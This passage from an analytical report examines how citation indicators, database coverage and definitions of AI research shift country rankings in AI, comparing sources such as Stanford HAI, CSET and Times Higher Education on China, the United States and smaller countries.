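Thelwall and Jiang (2025), in *Is OpenAlex Suitable for Research Quality Evaluation*, tried to find out which scores are closer to the truth when two databases disagree. They used 28.7 million journal articles from 2014 to 2020 to calculate 32 indicators, varying the source of the citations, the formula, the reference set and the field classification. They then tested the indicators on 97,816 articles that British universities had submitted to the 2021 Research Excellence Framework, a national exercise in which expert panels grade research from one to four stars.

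The organisers destroyed the panels' grades for individual articles, so Thelwall and Jiang first planned to give each article its department's average grade. They made this a secondary test after noticing that better departments had submitted more old articles, which favours indicators that do not adjust for age. For the main test, they had ChatGPT grade each article five times from its title and abstract, using the panels' instructions, and averaged the results.

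Citation counts from OpenAlex matched the grades slightly better than those from Scopus. The OpenAlex counts were higher for 75% of the British articles and lower for 15%, so the extra coverage seems to help. The reference set worked best when it contained only articles in both databases. The broadest classification, with four areas of science, worked better than the narrower ones.

Field normalisation helped surprisingly little. With all seven years together, the normalised score did only slightly better than a raw citation count, and within a single year the raw count did better than any normalised score. Normalising seemed to help mainly by adjusting for the age of publications. Thelwall and Jiang suggest that heavily cited fields tend to produce better work, in which case adjusting for field discards useful information. Ioannidis and colleagues had raised the same possibility.

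This finding is weaker than it looks because ChatGPT might recognise well-known articles or favour topics that attract citations, and either would make raw counts look better. Thelwall and Jiang say it is unsafe to draw strong conclusions about which formula is best. The correlations also varied greatly between fields, and computer science, with 4,103 articles, was one of four in which the indicators showed no clear pattern. The study therefore gives no good reason to prefer one indicator for AI. It also cannot show which indicator gives the fairest comparison between countries, because every article came from a British university.

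### How much each rule moves countries

Three of the rules have been tested on whole countries, and their effects can be put in order.

| Change of rule | Largest change in a country's score | Largest change in rank | Countries compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full counting to fractional counting by author | 0.25 (Sweden) | Five places (United States) | 25 |
| Ratio of averages to MNCS | 0.06 (Denmark), among the top ten | Three places (Ireland and Sweden), among the top ten | 58 |
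| One alternative to full counting for another | 0.04 (Russia) | About one place for the United States | 25 |

The choice of database is harder to rank against these rules. If Mok's ratio is typical, it may change the level of the scores more than any of them. Its effect on country rankings seems small for science as a whole, but most of that evidence concerns journal articles, and much AI research appears at conferences, which the databases cover and classify differently. For AI, it would be reasonable to rank the choice of database above the order of averaging, though no direct test supports this.

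The effect of switching from FWCI or MNCS to RCR can't yet be ranked against the effects of other changes, because no one has published a comparison for countries. RCR does agree closely with the other two indicators for biomedical papers and for universities. But it leaves out most AI papers, and changing which papers are counted can move a country further than any change in how they are scored.

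## How the definition of AI research changes the scores

Before analysts can score a country's AI papers, they have to decide which papers are about AI. Databases mostly sort papers by traditional disciplines, and AI cuts across them. There is no universally accepted way to pick out AI articles, according to *New features*, a post by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which builds public tools for tracking research. The analyst's definition of AI determines which papers enter a country's average and, often, which other papers those are compared with.

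### Ways of finding AI papers

The simplest way to define AI research is to search titles and abstracts for a list of keywords. *Definition of the research and innovation field of "Artificial Intelligence"* (Beckert and Kroll, 2024), written for the German innovation research institute Fraunhofer ISI, compares published definitions of AI and finds that their keyword lists differ greatly. The OECD's 2020 list has 168 terms, and expert reviewers thought 39 of them were somewhat general, including "robot" and "text mining". Another list has only 20 terms, but they include "prediction" and "big data", which would match many papers unrelated to AI.

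Liu, Shapira and Yue built a more careful list in 2021. They began with ten core terms, such as "machine learning", and collected 204 other keywords that appeared often in AI journals. They checked how often each keyword appeared together with a core term. They automatically added keywords that did so at least 70% of the time and reviewed those between 30% and 70% by hand. The final list leaves out "computer vision", although it is one of the largest areas of AI.

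Keyword lists also go out of date. In 2023, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) was using a list of 104 English terms that did not include "transformer" or "large language model". Beckert and Kroll wrote their own list, with 19 main entries and 72 subentries, because they found none that covered both language models and older kinds of AI.

A second method is to use a database's own AI category. In the OECD figures that Hung analysed, a paper counts as AI if OpenAlex tags it as "AI" or "machine learning". Papers on computer vision, speech recognition or language processing count only if they also have one of those two tags, so the total is probably conservative. Automatic categories can also include odd topics. Beckert and Kroll found "zebrafish" among the AI topics that an OECD tool offered for Scopus data, though that topic returned few papers.

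A third method is to train a program on papers that experts have already labelled. Authors who post papers on arXiv, the preprint server that many AI researchers use, choose subject labels, and volunteer editors check them. CSET trained a classifier on these labels, treating six categories as AI: artificial intelligence, language, computer vision, machine learning, multiagent systems and robotics. In a test on papers not used for training, 89% of the papers it marked as AI had an AI label (precision), and it found 87% of all papers with an AI label (recall).

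Toney-Wails, Schoeberl and Dunham (2024) gave the same kind of task to GPT chatbots, which agreed with arXiv's labels 94% of the time. Accuracy can be misleadingly high when AI papers are rare, though. Only about 16% of the papers in CSET's test set were AI papers, so a program that labeled every paper as not AI would have been right about 84% of the time.

Finally, analysts can count only papers from a list of leading conferences. These papers have all passed a demanding review, but the list leaves out most of the field and can still include papers on other subjects. CSET's list of 13 conferences includes the International Conference on World Wide Web, so a 2013 study of Silk Road, an anonymous online marketplace, counts as an AI paper.

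### Four searches of the same literature

Beckert and Kroll give the most attention to a test in *Identifying AI Research* (Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham, 2023), the CSET report that introduced the classifier described above. Schoeberl and colleagues ran four searches on about 72.6 million publications from 2010 onwards. Beckert and Kroll describe this collection as AI-relevant, but it covers all of science.

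Besides the keywords and the classifier, Schoeberl and colleagues tested "fields of study", a system that compares a paper's text with descriptions of each field. They counted a paper as AI if artificial intelligence or machine learning was among its three best-matching subfields. They also tested clusters of papers that cite one another, counting every paper in a cluster as AI if most of them seemed to be about AI.

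| Search | AI publications found | With a Chinese institution | With an American institution | Share of papers from the 13 conferences found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 2.49 million | 44% | 13% | 50% |
| Fields of study | 2.72 million | 41% | 13% | 44% |
| arXiv classifier | 2.71 million | 38% | 14% | 81% |
| Citation clusters | 1.73 million | 35% | 13% | 76% |

Three of the four searches returned similar totals, but the searches often found different papers. About 5 million publications counted as AI in at least one search, and only about 595,000 in all four. China's share varied by nine percentage points across the searches and the American share by one, but China published the most by a wide margin in all four.

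The choice of definition could still change the countries' average citation scores, which Schoeberl and colleagues did not calculate. American researchers contributed to 45% of the papers from the 13 conferences and Chinese researchers to 25%, but their keyword search missed half of these papers. If the missed papers had the same mix of countries, they included about 20,000 American papers, equal to 6% of the American papers the search found, and about 11,000 Chinese papers, equal to 1% of the Chinese papers it found.

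If the papers the search found average 1.0 in both countries, and the ones it missed, from the field's most selective venues, average 5.0, then adding the missed papers would raise the American average to 1.23 and the Chinese average to 1.04. The 5.0 is a guess, but any high score would have the same kind of effect. A search that misses these venues lowers the average most for a country that publishes a large part of its work there.

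Schoeberl and colleagues recommend the classifier for papers in English. It did best on the conference papers, though partly because its training data contained many of them. The conference figures slightly understate how well all four searches did, because some of the papers they missed, like the one on Silk Road, were arguably not about AI. For papers in Chinese, the team recommends keywords, even though this means using different methods for different languages. It had not tested the Chinese keywords directly.

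### The kind of publication can reverse the order

Restricting the search to certain kinds of publication changes the results more than the choice of search method does. Beckert and Kroll collected country shares from several sources, including Stanford HAI's AI Index, which takes its publication data from CSET. The table combines two of their comparisons with the figures from Schoeberl and colleagues.

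| AI publications counted | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds, found by the arXiv classifier, since 2010 | 14% | 38% |
| Papers at the 13 leading conferences, since 2010 | 45% | 25% |
| Papers in preprint repositories, 2021 | 23% | 12% |
| Citations to papers in preprint repositories, 2021 | 29% | 21% |

China's share of all AI publications is nearly three times that of the United States, but the American share of papers at the leading conferences and in the repositories is nearly twice China's. All of these papers can reasonably count as AI research.

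In a count of AI papers from 2013 to 2022 in dblp, a bibliography of computer science, the United States had 38.7% of the papers and Germany ranked third. When Beckert and Kroll made a comparable search of OpenAlex, Germany ranked fifth. They suspect that dblp, which a German university helps to run, contains a disproportionate number of papers by German researchers.

Even a single source's figures can change considerably between editions. For 2021, the AI Index's 2022 edition gave the United States 29.5% of citations to AI conference papers and China 15.3%, while the 2023 edition gave them 23.9% and 22.0%. Beckert and Kroll note that the later edition does not explain the change.

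### How the indicators treat conference papers

Much important AI work appears at conferences, so the databases' rules for conference papers matter more in AI than in most fields. Neither edition of the Leiden Ranking includes conference proceedings in the MNCS. CWTS's *Data* (2025) calls their absence from the Web of Science edition an important limitation in computer science.

In the edition based on OpenAlex, however, CWTS accepts publications in book series that pass its other tests. Some AI conferences publish in book series. The European Conference on Computer Vision, for example, uses Springer's *Lecture Notes in Computer Science*. The MNCS could therefore include a paper from one leading conference and leave out an equally good paper from another.

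CWTS also accepts only publications in English. This probably raises China's average, since papers in Chinese tend to get few citations from the international literature. Between 16% and 26% of the publications in the four CSET searches had a title or abstract in Chinese, although some of these also had one in English.

Elsevier and OpenAlex include conference papers and normally compare them with other conference papers, because both adjust for document type. If conference papers in AI averaged 5 citations and journal articles averaged 10, a conference paper with 10 citations would score 2.0, while a journal article with 10 would score 1.0. The conference average includes papers from many small, little-cited events, so papers from the leading conferences probably score very high. A country that sends its best work to those conferences would gain under FWCI and lose under MNCS.

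In an online discussion in 2025, a user who had read OpenAlex's code said that it grouped an article with conference papers only if it had linked the article to a source it classed as a conference. Without that link, OpenAlex compared the paper with ordinary articles.

In *Issues with OA FWCI and citation percentiles*, de Zwaan (2025) tried to recalculate OpenAlex's FWCI for 2018 journal articles in one subfield. The recalculated scores were within 10% of OpenAlex's for only 230 articles. One article with 14 citations scored 3.4 in OpenAlex and 1.4 in de Zwaan's calculation. According to OpenAlex's *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026), OpenAlex has since replaced its calculation with one that guarantees an average of 1.0 for any group of comparable papers. The 2025 discrepancies may therefore have disappeared, but rankings that used the older scores may still contain them.

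### Preprints and split citations

AI researchers often post a preprint months before the conference or journal version appears, and other researchers may cite either one. A database can add these citations together if it has one record for both versions, but if it has two records, the citations split between them.

Suppose a paper has 30 citations, 18 to the preprint and 12 to the published version, and similar papers average 6. A database that combines the two versions into one record gives the paper a score of 5.0. If it keeps them as separate records, they score 3.0 and 2.0, and a country credited with both has two papers that average 2.5. A database that leaves out preprints might count only the 12 citations to the published version and score the paper 2.0.

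OpenAlex matches each reference to a record by its DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication), or by less reliable details if it has no DOI. A preprint and its published version can have different DOIs, so accurate totals depend on OpenAlex linking them as the same work. CSET removes duplicates when it combines databases. Its later classifiers ran on more than 260 million publications from six sources, according to CSET's *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*.

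No one seems to have measured how many AI citations go missing in this way, or whether some countries lose more than others. Countries whose researchers post many preprints probably lose the most. Splitting citations between duplicate records also lowers the expected citations, because the duplicates count toward the field's average, so the net effect on a country's score is hard to predict.

### An AI paper can belong to another field

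After analysts choose the AI papers, the indicator compares each one with other papers. Databases can classify a medical AI paper, like the chest X-ray study described earlier, as either radiology or AI, and this choice can reverse the order of two countries.

Two new imaginary countries, again called P and Q, have 100 papers each. P's papers are on learning methods and have 12 citations each. Q's are on medical imaging and have 10 citations each. All 200 papers are of the same age and type, and the expected number of citations per paper is 10 in AI and 5 in radiology.

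| How the papers are scored | Country P | Country Q |
|---|---|---|
| P's papers as AI, Q's as radiology | 12 / 10 = 1.2 | 10 / 5 = 2.0 |
| All papers as AI | 12 / 10 = 1.2 | 10 / 10 = 1.0 |
| P's papers as AI, Q's as both | 12 / 10 = 1.2 | 10 / 6.67 = 1.5 |
| RCR | No score | 0.5 |

Q leads by a wide margin if its papers count as radiology, and P leads if they count as AI. The third row uses the harmonic mean of 10 and 5, which is Elsevier's rule for papers with two categories. If a database puts some of Q's papers in radiology and the rest in AI, Q's average is 1 plus the proportion in radiology, so Q overtakes P when more than a fifth of its papers count as radiology.

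Both classifications are defensible. Comparing Q's papers with other radiology papers shows how much attention they get from researchers in the field where they appear. Comparing them with other AI papers shows how well cited they are within AI research, but it lowers Q's score because researchers on its topic cite less.

CWTS uses narrower fields, so it might compare Q's papers only with other papers on AI for medical scans. Q's score would then depend on how often its papers were cited compared with other countries' papers on the same problem.

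CSET's *Locating AI Research in the Map of Science* describes one such mixed field, a cluster of 755 publications on detecting skin cancer with neural networks that classify images. The cluster falls under medicine, but between half and three quarters of its papers are about AI. Under the majority rule that Schoeberl and colleagues used for clusters, all 755 would count as AI research.

### What the RCR can measure

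In the example, the RCR covers only Q. P's papers on learning methods are not in PubMed, so they have no score, rather than a score of zero. Q's papers have an RCR of 0.5 because, like the tumour paper described earlier, they get 2 citations a year against an expected 4. The same papers therefore score 2.0 against radiology and 0.5 against the NIH benchmark.

There seems to be no published figure for the share of AI papers that are in PubMed, but it is unlikely to be much more than half. Nearly half of the AI publications that Stanford HAI counted in 2024 were conference papers or repository preprints, and PubMed holds few of either from computer science. The share is probably far lower than half, because many of the remaining papers appear in computing and engineering journals.

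A country's average RCR can mislead readers because it leaves out papers that have no RCR. Suppose a country has 90 AI papers on learning methods and 10 on medical imaging, and only the imaging papers have RCRs, averaging 1.5. An analyst who searched iCite for the country's AI papers would report an average of 1.5 based on a tenth of its output, however good or bad the other 90 papers were.

The RCR is therefore useful for assessing a country's biomedical AI research and how much biomedical researchers cite it, but it cannot rank countries on AI as a whole. The body of AI research it can measure may be growing. AI-related publications made up between 5.8% and 8.8% of research output in the natural sciences in 2025 and had grown by 26% in a year, according to a United Nations University summary of the 2026 AI Index. Those figures cover the natural sciences in general, so they do not show how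 much of the growth is in PubMed.

### Papers that mention AI get more citations

Science Editor's *The Citation Advantage of AI-Related Publications* covers 44,640 Web of Science publications from 2023 and 2024 whose titles contained an AI-related keyword, such as "LLM" or "ChatGPT". Their median score on Clarivate's field-normalised indicator was 2.2. The median was still 1.9 when they were compared only with papers in the same journal and year.

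The median paper in an ordinary field scores only about 0.5, so the typical AI-related paper scored about four times as high. The median score for AI-related papers was above 1.0 in 231 of 246 research areas. It was 8.5 in language and linguistics, 7.1 in education and 6.1 in philosophy.

The sample exaggerates the advantage for AI research in general. A title keyword can match an editorial about ChatGPT as well as a paper on a new algorithm, and the years covered include the first rush of interest after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The papers were also recent, so in little-cited fields a few early citations were enough for a high score. Science Editor warns that some authors may add AI terms to their titles to attract attention. Such papers would also count toward any country total based on keywords.

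Even a smaller advantage would change what a score of 1.0 means for AI. Suppose AI papers worldwide average 2.0 when compared with their journals' fields. A country whose AI papers average 1.5 would then be 50% above the world average for those fields but 25% below the world average for AI. Readers who see only the 1.5 would probably think the country performs strongly.

The advantage can also favour some countries over others. If one country's researchers write mostly about AI in education and another's write about learning algorithms for AI journals, the first country gets a higher score for working on a topic that is new and popular in its field, while the second doesn't because most papers in its reference set are also about AI. Treating all AI papers as one field would remove this advantage, but it would bring back Q's problem, where papers from a little-cited area are compared with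 papers from a highly cited one.

### Differences among AI subfields

Even papers that everyone would call AI research differ in how many citations they attract. In *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024, divided into general AI, computer vision, machine learning, natural language processing, and web search and information retrieval. Computer vision had the greatest academic impact, and the impact of all five subfields grew.

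Over a shorter period, language research came out ahead. Beckert and Kroll describe a study of 47,331 arXiv papers from January to September 2023, adjusted for how long each paper had had to collect citations. Natural language processing was the main category for 16% of the papers but for half of the 40 most cited, and 36 of those 40 dealt with large language models. This doesn't contradict the longer comparison, because the study covered only a few months of citations at the height of the excitement about ChatGPT and looked at the most cited papers.

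Neither study scored countries, but the earlier example of computer vision and learning theory shows how country scores could be affected. Treating AI as one field favours countries that specialise in its most cited topics, which in 2023 probably meant language models. Separate benchmarks for each subfield would remove most of that advantage. Scopus has separate categories for AI and computer vision, but it assigns papers by where they are published, so a vision paper in a general AI journal would still be compared with AI papers on all topics.

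## Which countries lead in published rankings of AI research

Analysts seem to have ranked countries in AI research by only one of the three indicators, FWCI, and no known study applies all three to the same AI papers. Readers can only infer how the three would differ from the FWCI results and from rankings that use other citation measures. These rankings already disagree, with Switzerland, the United States, China or, in medical AI, the Netherlands in first place.

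### The rankings side by side

Two rankings use FWCI from Elsevier's Scopus. Times Higher Education published one for 2011 to 2015. The other, *A Comparative Analysis of the Performance of Leading Countries* (2024), compared 15 countries by their output since 1998 and by the quality of their papers over roughly the decade to 2022.

The other rankings use totals, shares or counts of top papers. Stanford HAI and Hung both use OpenAlex. An earlier edition of Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *2021 AI Index Report*, used Scopus and Microsoft Academic Graph. CSET compared China with the United States on highly cited papers and on papers at 13 leading conferences. Ellis (2025), in *New report shows China dominates in AI research*, summarises a study by Daniel Hook, chief executive of Digital Science, which owns the Dimensions database. Liu (2026), in *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布*, describes a Chinese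 index of AI innovation from the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China and Peking University.

Results published before 2025 carry the label "historical", since the balance between countries has moved a good deal since then.

| Source | Measure | Database and papers | Years | Credit for joint papers | Leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times Higher Education (historical) | FWCI | Scopus, AI papers | 2011–2015 | Probably full | Switzerland, Singapore, Hong Kong, United States; China 34th |
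| *A Comparative Analysis of the Performance of Leading Countries* (historical) | FWCI and citations per paper | Scopus, AI papers of 15 countries | Decade to about 2022 | Probably full | Switzerland |
| Same | Papers in top-ranked journals | Same | Same | Probably full | Hong Kong and Singapore |
| Stanford HAI, 2021 edition (historical) | Share of citations to journal papers | Microsoft Academic Graph | 2020 | Unclear | China 20.7%, United States 19.8% |
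| Same | Share of citations to conference papers | Same | 2020 | Unclear | United States 40.1%, China 11.8%, European Union 10.9% |
| CSET (historical) | Papers in the most cited 5% | CSET's combined databases, with preprints | 2019 | Probably full | United States and China level |
| Same | Share of papers at 13 leading conferences | Same | 2019 | Probably full | United States 51%, China 31% |
| Stanford HAI, 2026 edition | Share of citations | OpenAlex, English-language computer science papers that a classifier marks as AI | 2024 | Full | China 20.6%, Europe 19.5%, United States 12.6% |
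| Same | Papers among the 100 most cited | Same database | 2024 | Full | United States 46, China 41 |
| Hung | Share of papers | OpenAlex, papers tagged AI or machine learning | 2025 | Fractional | China 35.9%, European Union 12.4%, United States 12.0%, India 9.8% |
| Ellis | Share of "citation attention" | Dimensions, about 60,000 papers | 2024 | Unclear | China, over 40% |
| Liu | Highly cited papers at top AI conferences | Chinese innovation index | 2025 | Unclear | United States ahead of China |

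"Probably full" in the three Scopus rows is inferred from Elsevier's FWCI figures normally crediting every country on a paper in full. That is why Wagner and colleagues needed a special fractional version for their study of openness.

### Why Switzerland leads on FWCI

Times Higher Education listed ten countries and regions by FWCI. The margins of error in the last column are my rough estimates, based on the lognormal assumption from the earlier discussion of averages.

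| Country or region | Papers, 2011–2015 | Papers a year | FWCI | Approximate margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 1,685 | 337 | 2.71 | ± 0.21 |
| Singapore | 2,432 | 486 | 2.24 | ± 0.15 |
| Hong Kong | 2,205 | 441 | 2.00 | ± 0.14 |
| United States | 25,471 | 5,094 | 1.79 | ± 0.04 |
| Italy | 6,221 | 1,244 | 1.74 | ± 0.07 |
| Netherlands | 2,458 | 492 | 1.71 | ± 0.11 |
| Australia | 5,227 | 1,045 | 1.69 | ± 0.07 |
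| Germany | 7,957 | 1,591 | 1.66 | ± 0.06 |
| Belgium | 1,537 | 307 | 1.64 | ± 0.13 |
| United Kingdom | 10,120 | 2,024 | 1.63 | ± 0.05 |

Switzerland's lead over Singapore is larger than ordinary luck would explain, but it could still depend on very few papers. Two papers with scores of about 400 each would add 0.47 to an average over 1,685 papers, which is the whole gap between the two countries. The order from fifth to tenth place means little, because only 0.11 separates Italy from the United Kingdom.

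China ranked first in output, with 41,000 papers, but only 34th on FWCI, because output is a total and FWCI is an average. Multiplying a country's paper count by its FWCI gives its total normalised score. The United States scored 25,471 × 1.79, or about 45,600. China would have needed an FWCI of about 1.11 to match that. It probably fell short, because among Chinese institutions with more than 500 AI papers, only the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences scored above the world average of 1. So in those years the United States probably led on total field-normalised citations, China led on papers, and Switzerland led on average FWCI.

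Rankings also depend on how many papers a country must publish to be included. Stanford HAI published a chart of countries' FWCI in its 2021 edition, again from Scopus, and left out every country with 1,000 or fewer peer-reviewed AI publications in 2020 to reduce noise in the scores. If we apply a threshold of 1,000 papers a year to the Times Higher Education list, without changing the citation counts or the formula, Switzerland, Singapore, Hong Kong, the Netherlands and Belgium all drop out and the United States moves from fourth to first.

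The threshold would have been easier to meet by 2020, because output had grown everywhere. American output in 2019 was about 2.75 times its 2014 level. If Swiss output grew by the same factor from 337 papers a year, it would have reached roughly 930, so a few dozen papers may have determined whether Switzerland, the country with the highest average, appeared on the chart.

The chart plotted each country's FWCI against the number of papers its universities wrote with companies. The United States had more than double the European Union's total of these papers for 2015 to 2019. But the FWCI covered all of a country's peer-reviewed AI papers, so the chart can't show whether the papers written with companies had more impact than the rest.

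*A Comparative Analysis of the Performance of Leading Countries* again ranks Switzerland first on both FWCI and plain citations per paper, which suggests that its lead does not depend on field normalisation. The two studies' results are not independent, though, because both use Scopus data from overlapping years. The later study also compared only 15 countries, so some smaller country may have scored higher.

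Full counting probably raises Switzerland's score, but Switzerland would probably lead without it. In the recalculation for all of science, Switzerland's MNCS fell by 14% when authors shared the credit for joint papers. The same fall in AI would leave it at about 2.33, still above Singapore's unadjusted score. I have only moderate confidence in this estimate, because the bonus for joint papers may be larger in AI than in other fields.

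In the later study, Hong Kong and Singapore did best at placing papers in the top 1%, 5% and 10% of journals, while Switzerland did best on citations. The reason for the difference is fairly clear, since the journal measure rates where a paper is published, and a paper in a prestigious journal can go uncited. The journal measure also captures little of the work presented at conferences.

### Two leaders from the same data

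Most published rankings differ in several ways, so it is hard to tell which difference caused a disagreement. Stanford HAI's figures for 2024 are more useful because they use the same database, year and counting rule but change the statistic.

| AI publications, 2024 | China | United States | China as a multiple of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all papers | 17.8% | 7.3% | 2.4 |
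| Share of citations | 20.6% | 12.6% | 1.6 |
| Papers among the 100 most cited | 41 | 46 | 0.9 |
| Citation share divided by paper share | 1.16 | 1.73 | 0.7 |

China leads by a wide margin on papers and by a smaller one on citations, while the United States leads on the most-cited papers. I calculated the last row by division to estimate how well cited each country's average paper is relative to all the papers in the data. By this estimate, the American average is about 50% above the Chinese one and about the same as Europe's, which is 1.76.

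The division works only if the citations are to papers published in 2024. If they are citations made during 2024 to papers of any age, the estimate is cruder.

This is the closest the recent data come to an FWCI or MNCS for the two largest producers. All the papers are from one year, so if AI were treated as a single field with one document type, average normalised scores would rank the countries in the same order as the last row. A finer field classification could change that order, but with a gap of 50%, I think the United States would probably still be ahead of China on most versions of FWCI.

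The United States' lead in the top 100 may depend on how Hong Kong is counted. Stanford HAI credits Hong Kong separately, with 15 papers. Some of these may also have authors in mainland China, so a combined total for China and Hong Kong could be anywhere from 41 to 56, against 46 for the United States. The combined total would be higher than the US total if at least six of the Hong Kong papers had no mainland author.

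The list of 100 papers also covers only about 0.04% of the year's AI publications, and papers can still enter or leave it as citations come in. The trend is more convincing than any single year. Between 2021 and 2024, the United States fell from 64 of the top 100 papers to 46, while China rose from 33 to 41.

China's position seems to weaken as the definition of a top paper gets stricter. CSET found that China had half as many papers as the United States in the world's most cited 5% in 2010, and the same number in 2019. In 2021, the United States still had nearly twice as many papers as China in the top 100. The stricter threshold probably explains the difference, but this isn't proven because the two analyses use different data.

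Joint papers can't explain the 2019 tie. Papers with both Chinese and American authors made up 24% of each country's highly cited AI output, and splitting them equally would lower both countries' counts by the same amount.

The United States does better in older Web of Science data. In *A Bibliometric Analysis of Highly Cited Artificial Intelligence Publications* (2024), ten of the 15 institutions with the largest number of highly cited AI articles were American and two were Chinese. But among the ten countries with the most such articles, Canada had the highest average, with 348 citations per article across 152 articles. Even among highly cited papers, the country with the highest average is smaller than the country with the highest total.

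The University of Marburg's *China is churning out AI research but 'decoupled' from global networks* (2024) reports that the United States has also been the leading AI research nation in the Nature Index, which tracks papers in a selected group of journals. Six of the index's ten "rising institutions" for 2019 to 2023 were Chinese, but that ranking measures improvement, so it is consistent with a US lead.

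### Journals and conferences

In the 2021 edition, Stanford HAI reported AI journal and conference papers separately for 2020, and each type had a different leader in citations. China had 20.7% of citations to journal papers and the United States 19.8%. For conference papers, the United States had 40.1% and China 11.8%. Both pairs of figures come from the same database and year, so we can be confident that the type of publication caused the reversal.

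The distinction between journal and conference papers matters for these indicators because CWTS leaves conference proceedings out of the MNCS, while FWCI includes them. The journal figures give a rough idea of what a journals-only average would look like. In 2020, China had 18.0% of journal papers and the United States 12.3%. Dividing each country's share of citations by its share of papers gives 1.15 for China and 1.61 for the United States, so the average American journal paper had about 40% more citations than the average Chinese one.

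The gap was much wider for conference papers. China overtook the United States in share of AI conference papers in 2019. If the two countries published about the same number in 2020, the average American paper had about 3.4 times as many citations as the average Chinese one. This estimate is rough because the 2020 conference data were incomplete.

Suppose that China and the United States each publish half their papers in journals and half at conferences. Suppose also that Chinese papers score 1.0 in both, while American papers score 1.4 in journals and 3.4 at conferences. An indicator that covers only journals would put the United States ahead by 1.4 to 1.0, so the two countries would look fairly similar. An indicator that covers both would put the United States ahead by 2.4 to 1.0, so it would look like a clear leader.

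I expect MNCS to show a smaller American lead over China than FWCI does. The direction of the difference seems fairly safe, but its size is a guess, since the figures date from 2020 and CWTS's exclusion of non-English papers probably raises China's average further.

More recently, according to Liu, Li Xiuquan of the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China said that China still had fewer highly cited papers at top AI conferences than the United States. The statement is credible partly because a Chinese institute has little reason to understate China's performance. It agrees with CSET's older count, in which China's share of papers at 13 leading conferences rose from 13% in 2010 to 31% in 2019, while the American share fell only from 55% to 51%.

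The index itself provides much less information about citations. It scores 46 countries on 41 measures, including data centres, patents, open-source projects and venture capital, so a country's score could change by several points without any change in how often its papers are cited. In the 2026 edition, the United States scored 78.44 and China 60.49, and the third-placed country was 20.5 points behind China. The US lead over China narrowed from 22.02 points for 2023 to 17.95 for 2025.

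### Why one report gives China 21% of citations and another over 40%

For 2024, Stanford HAI gives China 20.6% of AI citations, while Ellis gives it more than 40% of global citation attention. Part of the difference comes from the 39% of papers without a known country, which Stanford HAI keeps in its totals. If those papers also received 39% of citations, excluding them would raise China's share to about 34%. The actual increase is probably smaller, because papers with incomplete records tend to be cited less.

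The cause of the remaining gap of at least six percentage points is much less certain. Hook's study covers about 60,000 AI publications in 2024, and Stanford HAI's covers about 258,000, so Hook must have used a much narrower definition of AI. Chinese papers may do better within that narrower group. Dimensions may also record different citations from OpenAlex. And "citation attention" might be weighted by field or year rather than being a plain share of citations.

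The two sources agree more closely on output. Hook found that China published as many AI papers in 2024 as the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union combined. Stanford HAI puts China's share at 17.8% and the combined share of the United States and Europe at 18.3%. I therefore suspect that how each study measures citations explains more of the gap than which papers it includes, though only a recalculation could confirm this.

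China Daily (2025) reported that the United States leads in citations to AI papers and that China has 40.2% of the global total. If both statements refer to the same measure, the United States must also have more than 40.2%, and the two countries together more than 80%. This could happen only if joint papers counted in full for both countries, and even then it seems unlikely. The two statements probably describe different things, so the 40.2% figure is not useful for ranking.

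The same article gives a total of 954,500 AI journal papers for 2024, up from 308,900 in 2015. So there are three counts of AI papers for the same year:

| Source | AI papers in 2024 | China's share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Ellis | About 60,000, of all types | Equal to the United States, United Kingdom and European Union combined |
| Stanford HAI | About 258,000, of all types | 17.8%, or about 29% without papers of unknown origin |
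| China Daily | 954,500, journals only | 28.7% |

The largest count is 16 times the smallest, yet China's share is nearly the same in the second and third rows when papers of unknown origin are excluded. Hung, who uses fractional counting and a different definition of AI, puts China's share at 33.1% for that year. China's lead in the number of papers therefore looks solid, and the definition of AI only moderately affects the size of that lead.

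Even the output figures look odd over a longer period. In Hung's data, China's share of AI papers rose from 4.9% in 2000 to 28.7% in 2010, fell to 17.0% in 2015 and climbed to 35.9% in 2025. A change in which Chinese papers or affiliations the database recorded seems more likely than such a large relative decline in Chinese AI research during a national expansion. That change would also affect citation averages. If a database loses many little-cited papers from one country, that country's average goes up.

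*Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (2023) found that the United States had 17,760 more AI publications than China, a lead of 14%, and a higher total citation impact. The most likely reason is that the study adds up many years of papers, so the large American lead of the early 2000s still counts. I am less sure of this than of the other explanations, since the study's definition of AI may also differ.

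### Citations from home and abroad

None of the three indicators distinguishes domestic citations from foreign ones. This matters when comparing China with the United States, because Chinese AI papers get a larger share of their citations from their own country. *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* found that no more than half of the citations to Chinese AI research came from abroad, compared with more than half for American research. For Chinese papers among the most highly cited, CSET put the foreign share at 35%, although the number of foreign citations had risen steadily.

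A ranking by foreign citations alone would therefore favour China less. Suppose two countries each average 10 citations a paper and have the same normalised score. If 35% of one country's citations and 55% of the other's come from abroad, they average 3.5 and 5.5 foreign citations a paper.

Comparing countries by their foreign citations is unfair to large countries. If Chinese researchers write a third of all AI papers, about a third of the citations to any paper would come from China even if researchers didn't favour work from their own country. A small country like Switzerland gets nearly all its citations from abroad for the same reason. A fair comparison needs an expected value for each country's foreign citations, just as FWCI uses expected citations for a field.

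Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) calculated expected values of this kind in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*. Using about 2.0 million AI papers from 1990 to 2021 in OpenAlex, they counted how often each pair of countries collaborated and cited each other. They then compared the counts with random networks that had, on average, the same totals for each country.

In 2021, researchers in France wrote 198 papers with colleagues in Italy and 52 with colleagues in Tunisia. Those papers made up about 5% of Italy's international collaborations and almost 15% of Tunisia's, so France had a closer tie with Tunisia despite the smaller number of joint papers.

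On raw counts, China was challenging the United States and the European Union for the lead in both international collaborations and foreign citations. After adjusting for size, the United States had significantly strong collaboration with 46 countries between 2017 and 2021, while China had it with 17, mostly neighbours or countries with old ties to China. China and the United States collaborated with each other less than expected for their sizes, and the shortfall had been growing.

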